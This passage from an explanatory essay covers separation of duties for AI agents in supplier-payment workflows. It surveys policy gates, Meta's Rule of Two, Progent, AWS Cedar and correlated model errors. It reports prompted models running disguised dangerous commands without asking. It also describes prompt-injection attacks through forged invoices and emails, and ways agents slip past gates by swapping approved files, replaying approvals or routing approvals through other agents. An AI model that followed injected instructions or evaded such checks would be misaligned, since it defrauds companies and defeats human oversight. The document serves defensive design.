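| 3. Approve payment | 1, 2, 4 | Party C |
| 4. Release payment | 1, 3, 5 | Party B |
| 5. Reconcile | 4 | Party A |

The five steps need at least three parties, because steps 1, 2 and 3 all conflict with one another, and the last column shows that three are enough. An agent that counts as one party can perform at most two of the steps, because any three include at least one conflict. The only pairs it can perform are 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 5.

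In this allocation, party B both enters the invoice and releases the money, which the Texas Comptroller's rule for state agencies would ideally prevent. Adding a conflict between steps 2 and 4 prevents this, but it makes the first four steps all conflict with one another, so the minimum rises to four parties. The reconciler can still be whoever did step 1, 2 or 3. If the company wants an accountant who did none of the earlier steps, as in the well-separated office, it needs five parties.

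All these figures are counts of parties, but a log records accounts. Suppose an administrator created three accounts for one agent to use with different tools, and the agent uses them in the pattern above.

| Step | Account in the log | Check on account names | Check on parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supplier-bot | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | invoice-bot | Allowed | Refused: the same agent did step 1 |
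| 3 | approval-bot | Allowed | Refused |
| 4 | invoice-bot | Allowed | Refused |
| 5 | supplier-bot | Allowed | Allowed, if another party did step 4 |

The naive check finds different account names on each side of every conflict, so it lets the agent complete the payment alone. The agent would also satisfy a rule requiring at least three parties if the system counted account names. When the system checks the party behind each account instead, it stops the agent at step 2. The later rows assume that other parties carried out the steps the agent was refused. The agent may still reconcile the payment, because steps 1 and 5 do not conflict.

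This depends on an accurate list of who is behind each account. Simon and Zurko's authorisation system, Adage, grouped a user's accounts under a single "actor" so that administrators could write rules about people. They acknowledged that the system could not check whether the grouping was complete, and left administrators to verify it by other means. Keeping the list accurate is harder with agents, because software can create accounts and start sub-agents quickly. The first step of the check refuses accounts that are missing from the list, which at least prevents an unlisted account from passing as a new party. Whether two listed agents should count separately depends on how independent they are.

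### Whether anyone can finish the payment

Separation rules can be so strict that nobody can complete the work. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) compares this to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. Checking whether the work can be completed under the rules is called the workflow satisfiability problem. Given a set of steps *S*, a set of users *U*, a list of which users may perform which steps, and a set of rules, the workflow is satisfiable if there is a plan π: *S* → *U* that gives every step to an authorised user and breaks no rule.

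Suppose a company adopts the stricter list of conflicts, including 2-4, and has these five parties:

| Party | Steps it may perform |
|---|---|
| Omar, an accountant | 1, 5 |
| Ruth, an accounts payable clerk | 1, 2 |
| invoice-agent | 2, 4 |
| Martin, the budget holder | 3 |
| Priya, the treasurer | 3, 4 |

Steps 1 to 4 each have two candidates and step 5 has one, which makes 16 possible plans. Only five satisfy the rules. If Martin is away, one remains: Omar changes the bank details, Ruth enters the invoice, Priya approves it, invoice-agent releases the money and Omar reconciles.

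A system that checks each request only against earlier steps can miss that plan. Ruth changes the bank details and invoice-agent enters the invoice, and the check correctly allows both. Priya then approves the invoice in Martin's absence. Now nobody can release the payment, because invoice-agent entered the invoice and Priya approved it. To avoid this, the system has to check before each step whether the available parties could still finish the remaining steps. Here it could have reserved step 2 for Ruth or told Priya to leave the approval for Martin.

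*Authorization Enforcement in Workflows* (2013) tested two automated ways of giving such a guarantee, which can work before a process starts or while it is running. In *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) likewise said that a satisfiability algorithm could be used to check a design beforehand and to monitor it at run time.

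Wang and Li showed in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that satisfiability is NP-complete. This means that no known method stays fast in all cases as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) notes that the problem remains hard even when the only rules are pairs of steps that need different users. The proof starts from graph colouring, the same puzzle as the supplier payment.

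The result is less discouraging in practice, because business processes have few steps compared with the number of users. There are 320 billion ways to assign 200 users to five steps. But if at least five users may perform a step, the system can leave that step until last, since the other four steps can occupy at most four of those users. It then only has to search the steps with four or fewer candidates, which gives at most 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the difficult part of the calculation grows with the number of steps and hardly at all with the number of users. Crampton and colleagues improved the known limits on that calculation and extended the result to more kinds of rule.

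Some rules make the problem harder. A company might forbid two employees with a conflict of interest from doing a particular pair of steps between them, and if it can define such relationships however it likes, the shortcut no longer works. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) shows, however, that the problem remains tractable for rules that depend only on whether users belong to the same group. One such rule would require two agents to run on different companies' models.

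Checking a minimum number of parties is also manageable if the minimum is small. An administrator can confirm that no single account can do everything by examining each account once. To confirm that no two accounts can do so together, she has to examine every pair, or 19,900 pairs for 200 accounts. If the policy requires five parties, she has to rule out about 65 million groups of four. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is intractable, but note that it can be solved efficiently for small values of *k*.

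### When an approver is absent

A process that works when everyone is available may fail when one person is ill. In the company above, the payment process can still be completed without any one of Ruth, Martin, Priya or invoice-agent, if the others take the right steps. It cannot be completed without Omar, because nobody else may reconcile. In *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, Li, Tripunitara and Wang proposed making protection against such absences an explicit requirement. A policy might require that if any *s* users are removed, there are still *d* separate teams that each have the permissions for a critical task.

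Agents can serve as reserves in such a plan because they don't take holidays. But five agents that depend on one model provider may all stop working in the same outage, so a company that counts them as five reserves when it sets *s* would overestimate its protection.

Sandhu's voucher example covers absences such as lunch breaks, holidays and strikes. He would let a supervisor do a clerk's work without special permission, as long as the voucher's history then prevents her from approving the same voucher. He warned that without that history, letting supervisors take over clerks' steps would be extremely dangerous.

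If a supervisor prepares a voucher and no other supervisor is available to approve it, Sandhu offers several ways out. The office can cancel the voucher and start again, have a clerk redo the first step, or leave the data unchanged and let a clerk take over responsibility for it, as if the clerk's signature replaced the supervisor's. The last method saves time, but it would be risky with an agent. If Ruth could replace the agent's name with her own on an entry it made, the history would no longer show the agent's part, and the agent could then approve its own work. A company that allows this should have her compare the entry with the invoice, and should keep the agent's name in the history used to check who can approve the entry.

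### Meta's Rule of Two

A newer rule limits what an agent can do in combination and does not mention other parties. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October that year, responds to the threat of prompt injection. It covers three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

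Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the rule that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have "no more than two" of these three properties within a session. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a supplier's record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties for a job should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

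Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from strangers, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a hostile message could instruct it to find private information and send it out. Removing any one of the properties would stop the attack, because the bot would not read the message, would have no access to private information, or would be unable to send what it found.

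The rule builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, as McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Meta's version also covers changes of state, which matters for payments because someone who sends a forged invoice usually wants to move money and may not care about stealing data.

The agent that handled all five steps of the supplier payment had all three properties, because it read invoices from outsiders, used the accounting system and released money. To comply with the rule, the company could use one session to read each invoice and fill in a form, and a second session, with no access to the mailbox, to make the payment from the form. Instructions in an invoice's small print could then no longer directly reach the session that controls the money.

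But the forged account number would still be on the form. If the company trusts the form because its own agent produced it, the payment session appears to have only two of the three properties and sends the money to the forger. If the company treats the form as untrustworthy, which is safer, the payment session has all three and needs supervision. Separating the sessions helps only if the company tracks where the information came from.

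Meta's Rule of Two can therefore allow an arrangement that separation of duties forbids, or forbid one that it allows. An agent that works only from records staff have verified could perform all five steps with just properties B and C, which would satisfy the Rule of Two but break every separation rule in the table. If a company instead gave each step to a different agent that reads suppliers' emails, uses the accounting system and changes records there, the history would show no conflicts, but every agent would break the Rule of Two.

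Part of the difference follows from Li and colleagues' argument about sessions. A per-session limit restricts the damage one misled run can do, but doesn't require anyone else to check the result. The limit suits Meta's purpose because an agent that follows an injected instruction can use only the tools available in that session. It is weaker if the agent saves notes that it later reads and trusts in a session with different tools.

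A company can apply both kinds of limit. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, developed at Amazon, in which no party may both create an effect and authorise it, and no process that can read private data may also send it. For example, when an agent's program needs to read private source code, the step that reads the code has no network connection, and neither does any later step in the same plan. The restriction on later steps prevents the program from reading the code in one step and sending it out in the next.

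## Checking each action outside the model

If a company puts its separation rules only in the agent's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, nothing else stops a payment when the model breaks them. A rule such as "never approve an invoice you entered" is easy to write, and a good model will often follow it. But the model reads the rule as text, alongside any instructions in the small print of a forged invoice, and it may follow those instead.

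AWS, in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor, because prompt injection or the model's own errors can override the instructions in a prompt. The same post notes that a model can act on the world only through other software, such as a program that calls the bank or edits the record. A company can check actions at that point with a policy gate, a program outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each action before it runs.

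### How well a prompt works alone

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested what happens when the prompt is the only safeguard. Jing, an independent researcher, told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had them judge 150 cases, mostly computer commands. Some cases were harmless, some were openly dangerous, and some were written to hide their effects. Each model judged each case five times, for 2,250 calls in all, and the table shows the majority verdicts.

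| Model | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless commands not run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |

The three models together also permitted openly dangerous commands in 349 of 447 readable decisions, or 78.1 per cent.

These figures make the models look worse than they were, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone would grant its own request. But the prompt told the models to ask, so a perfectly obedient model would also have scored 100 per cent.

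Jing's other figures show that obedience was far from perfect. GPT-6 Astra chose to run the command in 67.3 per cent of its 750 replies, about 505, and asked for approval in the rest. Only 305 replies concerned cases outside the openly dangerous and disguised groups, so the model must have run at least about 200 of the 445 dangerous or disguised commands (45 per cent) without asking.

The models were also inconsistent. Even with randomness set to zero, five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time. A company that gets the right answer in a single test of its prompt therefore has little evidence that the next run will also be right.

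### What happens at the gate

Suppose invoice-agent wants to release a payment to a printing firm. With a policy gate in place, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a typed request, which names one operation from a fixed list and fills in set fields.
2. The gate reads the agent's identity, and that of the person it acts for, from their token.
3. The gate looks up the payment and the supplier in the company's own records and applies its rules.
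4. It returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" refers the request to a person, and silence counts as a refusal.
5. A separate program, the executor, carries out the permitted request. It holds the bank credentials, and the agent does not.
6. The gate and the executor log the decision and the result.

The request might look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "release_payment",
  "payment": "INV-2291",
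  "supplier": "Harlow Print",
  "account_ending": "4417",
  "amount": 3200
}
```

The request has no field for the requester's name because an agent could fill it in wrongly. The AWS post also distinguishes between details in a signed token, which a model cannot invent or alter, and the arguments of a request, which the gate has to check because the model supplies them.

Every request also has to pass through the gate. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, the long-standing security principle that a system should check each access when it happens rather than rely on a broad permission granted at the start. If the agent can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, it can pay suppliers without going through the gate.

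### A rule for releasing a payment

The company could write its rule for step 4 of the supplier payment as the pseudocode below. The gate checks the lines in order and stops at the first one that applies.

```
When a party asks to release a payment:

DENY   if any record needed below is missing
DENY   if the supplier is not on the approved list
DENY   if the account is not the one in the supplier's record
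DENY   if nobody has approved this payment
DENY   if the amount differs from the approved amount
DENY   if this party changed the supplier's bank details
       or approved this payment
ASK    if the amount is over $5,000
ASK    if the bank details changed in the last 30 days
ALLOW  otherwise
```

The line about earlier steps is a history-based rule, so it needs the list of who is behind each account. The gate also blocks any operation without its own rule.

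Suppose a forger uses a fake invoice to trick invoice-agent into changing Harlow Print's bank details. When the agent tries to release the payment, the gate blocks it because the agent also made the change. If the forger instead tricked the supplier-records clerk into making the change last week, the gate refers the payment to a person, who can phone the supplier. If the clerk made the change five weeks ago, the gate allows a $3,200 payment to the forger because it can check the account number only against the supplier's record, which is wrong.

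### Jing's test of a full gate

Jing also built a gate, for an agent that operates a Windows computer. The design has four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate checks it against 17 rules, an executor runs the actions the gate permits, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing assumed that the agent was hostile or under an attacker's control, but that it could not alter the gate, the rules or the log.

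The test had 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. Jing compared eight versions of the system. The table leaves out two that served as controls or intermediate stages.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
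|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate that accepts only typed requests | 22.2% (of 18 attacks) | 0% |
| Full design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a check on file contents | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The attack figures outside the third row cover 117 cases, because five of the 122 commands could not have run anyway. As with the prompts, Jing counted "ask" as permission, so an attentive human approver might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

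The text-checking gate blocked more than half the attacks but was easy to evade, because an attacker can write the same action in many ways, such as by using a file's abbreviated name or deleting the file through Python instead of the usual command. Typed requests avoid this problem because the gate doesn't have to interpret free text. The version that accepted only typed requests faced just 18 attacks, because the rest came as free text. Typed requests suit payments well, since a company can list the few operations its agents need.

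The largest late improvement came from the sandbox, which limits where a program can write, regardless of which command it uses. Adding it stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the full design. Jing attributes this gain to the operating system, not to the gate. For payments, the nearest equivalent would be a limit that the bank enforces, such as refusing to pay any account the company has not registered in advance.

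The results are less reassuring for openly dangerous operations. The sandboxed version still had a "false allow" rate of 23.0 per cent, which matches 17 of the 74 operations, though some of those 17 may have been "ask" verdicts.

The sandbox also caused all the wrongly blocked tasks. It first appeared to block 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks, but Jing found that five of these only read files, which the real sandbox permits, leaving six, or 11.1 per cent of the 54. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. A company could create the same conflict by setting a payment limit of $10,000 in its gate and $5,000 at its bank.

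The 7.7 per cent figure comes partly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6 per cent) took effect. The rates are similar, but none of these five attacks was among the five the model had predicted. In one of the attacks that took effect, the agent deleted a file on a different disk, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion. In a separate comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off, the sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it.

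### Defects that only testing revealed

Jing found four programming defects by running attacks, and none by reviewing the design. Three of them would matter in a payment system.

The first gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could therefore get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run the new version. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing addressed this by recording a digital fingerprint of the file during the gate's check and comparing it with the file's fingerprint just before execution. When the executor made this second check, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of altered actions and misused approvals, up from 61.3 per cent. A payment file has the same weakness if somebody can edit it between approval and release.

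Another defect let the agent use an approval more than once. The system blocked only 77.8 per cent of these replays until Jing made each approval expire on first use, which raised the figure to 100 per cent. The flaw was hard to notice because a replayed approval looked like a valid one in the results. In a payment system, the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

The third defect was in the log, which lost records without warning when several programs wrote to it at once. Two programs writing together lost 9.66 per cent of the records, and eight lost 31.32 per cent. Making the programs take turns stopped the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. As the log grew, it also slowed the gate. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry, which cut the time to under one millisecond.

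The remaining defect was a programming error that made some typed requests fail every time. The gate recorded each failure as a refusal, which made the system look safer than it was.

Jing's study is a single-author preprint that independent reviewers have not yet checked, and Jing designed both the gate and the attacks. All the tests ran on one Windows machine and involved operating-system commands, not invoices or payments. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, which is central to separation of duties.

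The gate was tested on all 313 cases but the prompted models on only a sample of 150, so the gap between 7.7 per cent and 89.8 per cent or more shows which did better, but not exactly by how much. The study is good evidence that a gate can block many actions that a prompt lets through, but its percentages do not predict how many forged invoices a payments gate would stop.

### Letting a model write the rules

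Jing's rules were fixed, but a company whose agents do many kinds of work would need different rules for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes them. If Ruth asks her agent to enter Harlow Print's March invoice, the model reads her request and, before it sees any outside material, writes rules listing the tools and arguments the job needs. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against those rules. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

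The rules may have to change as the agent learns more, and by then the model may have read a hostile document. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one, using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical statement can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

The new rules must allow only what the old rules allowed. Limiting the agent to one supplier's records would pass this test, but adding a tool that edits bank details would fail it and need approval.

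Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. In both tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that the model wrote good rules, but give little evidence of the value of the approval step. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was small.

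The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. With no defence, only 6.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and Progent reduced that to 0.5 per cent. The absolute benefit is smaller for a model that already resists such attacks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone manual rules, and that a hostile tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver protects against the second problem only if somebody reviews the expansions it flags, rather than approving them all automatically.

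Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. If Ruth asks the agent to pay whatever invoices are in the mailbox, paying a forged one is part of the task. The rules cover only the tool and its arguments, so they cannot directly express a condition such as "unless this agent entered the invoice".

### A commercial gate

Amazon sells a policy gate as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool request and checks it against the customer's rules. The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language, or describe them in English for a model to translate into Cedar.

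Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so software can analyse a set of rules mathematically before anyone uses them. In AWS's example, a retailer never gives bulk discounts on limited-edition products. A developer then limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units, and a customer ordering 73 units now gets a discount that the old rule would have blocked. The analysis reports the new rules as more permissive, even though the added condition looks stricter. This resembles Progent's comparison, but Progent uses it to hold back changes during a task, whereas AWS offers it to people editing rules.

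| | Progent | AgentCore Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | A model for each task, plus fixed rules if wanted | The customer, with a model's help if wanted |
| Request that no rule covers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Outcome of a check | Allow, or a fallback such as an error message or referral to the user | Allow or deny |
| Loosened rules | Need approval, unless the user has set this to automatic | Analysis can show what has changed |
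| Memory of earlier steps | Only through updates to the rules | Only through a newer kind of rule |

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a Cedar rule can only allow or deny. A company that wants an "ask" option therefore has to make the approval a separate step and require it before the payment. AWS's post explains the mechanism in detail but gives no attack rates to compare with Progent's.

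### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

A gate that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a fraud. With the $5,000 threshold above, an agent can pay a forger $18,000 in four payments of $4,500 without human review. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

Amazon has since addressed part of this gap with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. A rule can require an earlier step, count how often something has happened or keep a running total. In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gate refuses a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more, so the agent can make two transfers of 1,000 in that time but not a third. Another rule lets the agent pay only an account that it has looked up in the same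 session. This stops the agent from paying an invented account number, but it doesn't catch a forged number already in the supplier's record.

Limits based on running totals can fail when an agent sends several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals checks for a completed transfer, so two simultaneous payments could apparently use the same approval. AWS tells developers to let each step finish before starting one that depends on it, but a hostile agent has no reason to wait.

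A second weakness is that the history covers only one session. The calling application chooses the session number, and a new number resets the count. AWS states that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The risk is smaller if the company's own software assigns the number. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the platform then carries the number in a signed token that the agent cannot change.

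Sessions are a poor fit for separation of duties. The gateway keeps a separate history for each authenticated caller, even when callers share a session number. A rule that uses Ruth's history can stop her from both entering and approving an invoice, but that history alone does not show whether Martin approved the invoice she entered. A rule can also check only the past 24 hours at most, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so it would miss a change of bank details made weeks earlier. To cover both cases, the gate needs to check the payment system's own records, as the pseudocode rule does.

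Adding memory also reduces a company's assurance about what its rules allow, because Cedar's mathematical analysis does not work on rules that depend on past actions, according to InfoQ. These rules also require a complete and trustworthy log. If a log loses nearly a third of its records under load, as Jing's did, the entry showing that this agent created the invoice may be missing when a separation rule is checked.

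A programmed sequence of steps avoids some of these problems. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* recommends state machines, programs that define which steps may follow each step, with checks on the data passed between steps. In its post on Cedar, AWS objects that a hard-coded workflow by itself defeats the purpose of using a language model. This objection is fair for open-ended work, but paying a supplier rarely requires a new order of steps. The agent can still use its judgement within a step, for example to find out why an invoice and a purchase order don't match.

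Whether a gate stops a sequence of actions that nobody foresaw depends on how the company writes its rules. If the rules list forbidden sequences, an agent may find one that is missing. If they permit a payment only after a named series of steps by different parties, the gate blocks every other payment, which stops unforeseen tricks but also some legitimate exceptions. The stricter approach seems worth the inconvenience for moving money. It still covers only the routes the company has put behind the gate, so an agent that can also issue customer refunds through another system could send the forger his $18,000 that way.

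## Whether a second agent counts as a second party

Suppose the company has invoice-agent enter each invoice and approval-agent approve it. The list of who is behind each account shows two different agents, so the payment system finds no conflict. But the split is useful only if approval-agent would stop a payment that invoice-agent got wrong.

Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework, recommends using several agents when a process crosses a security or compliance boundary. It gives the example of financial services, where one agent often prepares a transaction and another validates it. Splitting the work also limits damage, because an attacker who takes over one agent gets only that agent's rights.

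Microsoft warns, however, that separate roles do not always require separate agents. One agent can often act as planner, reviewer and executor in turn, with different instructions for each role. Using one agent means fewer credentials to manage, fewer handovers to wait for and fewer components to monitor. Switching roles may also improve a draft, but an agent that reviews its own invoice under new instructions is still one party.

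Kovrr, which sells software for managing AI risk, doubts that two agents are enough to separate duties. Its *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For example, one agent may draft payment instructions, another may check their format, and a third may submit whatever passes the check. Each permission looks modest in a review, but together the three agents can make payments, a power that nobody decided to grant. Kovrr describes no real payment made this way. Jing cites both Microsoft's recommendation and Kovrr's objection, and warns that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another.

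Kovrr's remedy is to separate agents that propose actions from agents that approve them, with no chain of delegation from a proposer to an approver. This would block the handover described earlier, in which invoice-agent passed Martin's approvals to approval-agent. Invoice-agent could still put an invoice in the approval queue, but it could not instruct the agent that decides on it.

An orchestrating agent could get around this rule by starting both invoice-agent and approval-agent. Neither would delegate to the other, but the orchestrator could tell one to enter an invoice and the other to approve it. To prevent this, the company would also have to stop any agent from delegating to both a proposer and an approver.

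### The smallest group that can act

To find out whether a payment really needs approval-agent, a company has to consider every route to that payment, including unintended ones. Chen and colleagues' AuthorityLens framework does this by identifying, for each outcome, the groups of parties that could bring it about but would fail if any member were missing.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that compensates a client. The smallest group has one member if the case handler can pay directly, and two if the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer must approve it. Li and colleagues' rule sets a minimum number of parties in advance, whereas AuthorityLens measures how many a working system requires.

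The average across all outcomes is

*average required participation = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) ÷ n*

where *n* is the number of outcomes that the parties can achieve and *mᵢ* is the size of the smallest group that can achieve outcome *i*. For example, a small accounts department might have these four outcomes:

| Outcome | Groups that can achieve it | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's bank details change | invoice-agent | 1 |
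| An invoice enters the ledger | invoice-agent, or Ruth | 1 |
| Money leaves the bank | invoice-agent with approval-agent | 2 |
| A customer receives a refund | None | Not counted |

The average is (1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.33. If the company starts a second copy of invoice-agent with the same rights, the average stays at 1.33, because the copy is an alternative to the original. Chen and colleagues call this replication. If the company instead requires Omar to confirm every change of bank details, that outcome needs two parties and the average rises to about 1.67. Chen and colleagues call this separation, because Omar is now necessary.

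Adding rights can also undo a separation. If an administrator lets approval-agent prepare and release payments as well as approve them, that agent can send money out of the bank on its own. The average falls to 1, although the company still has the same two agents.

### Three coding tools

Chen and colleagues applied the measure to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and how many parties each outcome needed. The table shows nine of these configurations.

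| Tool and mode | Possible outcomes | Average participation | Other parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | The user, for 279 outcomes |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 1.467 | A model reviewer, for 279 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | None |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | None |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | None |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | The user, for 473 |
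| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | The user, for 473, and a model reviewer, for 541 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | The user, for 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 | The user, for 7, and a model reviewer, for 541 |

In the two Codex approval modes, the agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and needs a second party for another 279, so the average number of parties needed per outcome is (318 + 2 × 279) ÷ 597, or 1.467. Full Access adds only two outcomes. Its main effect is to remove the second party, since the agent can then achieve all 599 outcomes alone.

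OpenCode's Plan mode allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and one party can achieve any of them alone. Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way, but the agent can still change them through the command line or delegate the job to another agent. A company could leave the same gap by removing the "edit supplier" button from an agent's tools while still letting it upload a spreadsheet of supplier changes.

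The average can mislead because the measure counts a model and a person equally. In Gemini CLI, Yolo mode with model review scores 1.993 and Default mode without it scores 1.857, yet a person has to confirm only seven outcomes in Yolo mode, compared with 473 in Default mode. A company that relied on the average alone might replace nearly all its human approvals with a model's and record an improvement.

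A reviewer can also have powers of its own. In Codex's "Approve for me" mode, the model reviewer can achieve 134 outcomes without the main agent. The main agent can also achieve all of these alone, so for these outcomes the reviewer duplicates the main agent's authority and does not check it. In a payment process, an approving agent should not have permission to enter invoices or release money.

The results apply to particular versions of three software tools, none of which is a payment system. Chen and colleagues give every outcome equal weight, whereas a company would care more about a $50,000 payment than a corrected address. If they missed a route to an outcome, that outcome may need fewer parties than they reported. They also count every reviewer as a separate party, even one that is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews.

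### What a shared blind spot costs

A payment may require approval-agent's consent and still gain little from it, because approval-agent may make the same mistakes as invoice-agent. The share of payments that are wrong and still get through is

*wrong payments = share the preparer gets wrong × share of those errors the checker misses*

Suppose invoice-agent gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong, or 200 in every 10,000. A checker that misses 10 per cent of those errors lets 20 wrong payments through, or 0.2 per cent of all invoices. A checker that is prone to the same mistakes as invoice-agent and misses 60 per cent of the errors lets through 120, or 1.2 per cent. AuthorityLens would count two parties in both cases.

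A company has to measure the checker's miss rate on the preparer's own errors. A supplier of checking software might advertise a 10 per cent miss rate that it measured by planting random mistakes in invoices. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of those its own preparer makes. Citing earlier research, it adds that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. A company that upgrades invoice-agent should therefore test the checker again, even if the checker has not changed.

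Adding more checkers of the same kind does little to remove a shared blind spot. Suppose the weak checker always misses 110 of the 200 errors, perhaps because it misreads a certain invoice layout just as invoice-agent does, and misses 10 of the other 90 by chance. A second copy would probably catch about nine of those 10 but miss the same 110, so about 111 wrong payments would still go through.

### How often models make the same mistakes

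*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

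A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the preparer's will miss any mistake they both make, such as the same wrong account number. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

Using models from different companies may help less than a buyer would expect. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors on Helm only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also had more errors in common. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

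Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often a checker fails when the preparer does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this more directly by asking three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the models always err on the same cases.

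That correlation can be turned into a rough miss rate. If two models each err in 8 per cent of cases, the chance that one errs when the other has is

*0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.60*

If the errors were independent, the figure would be 8 per cent. The 60 per cent miss rate in the invoice example is therefore plausible for two leading models from different companies, at least if invoices resemble the cases in the test. A checker that can consult other records should do better.

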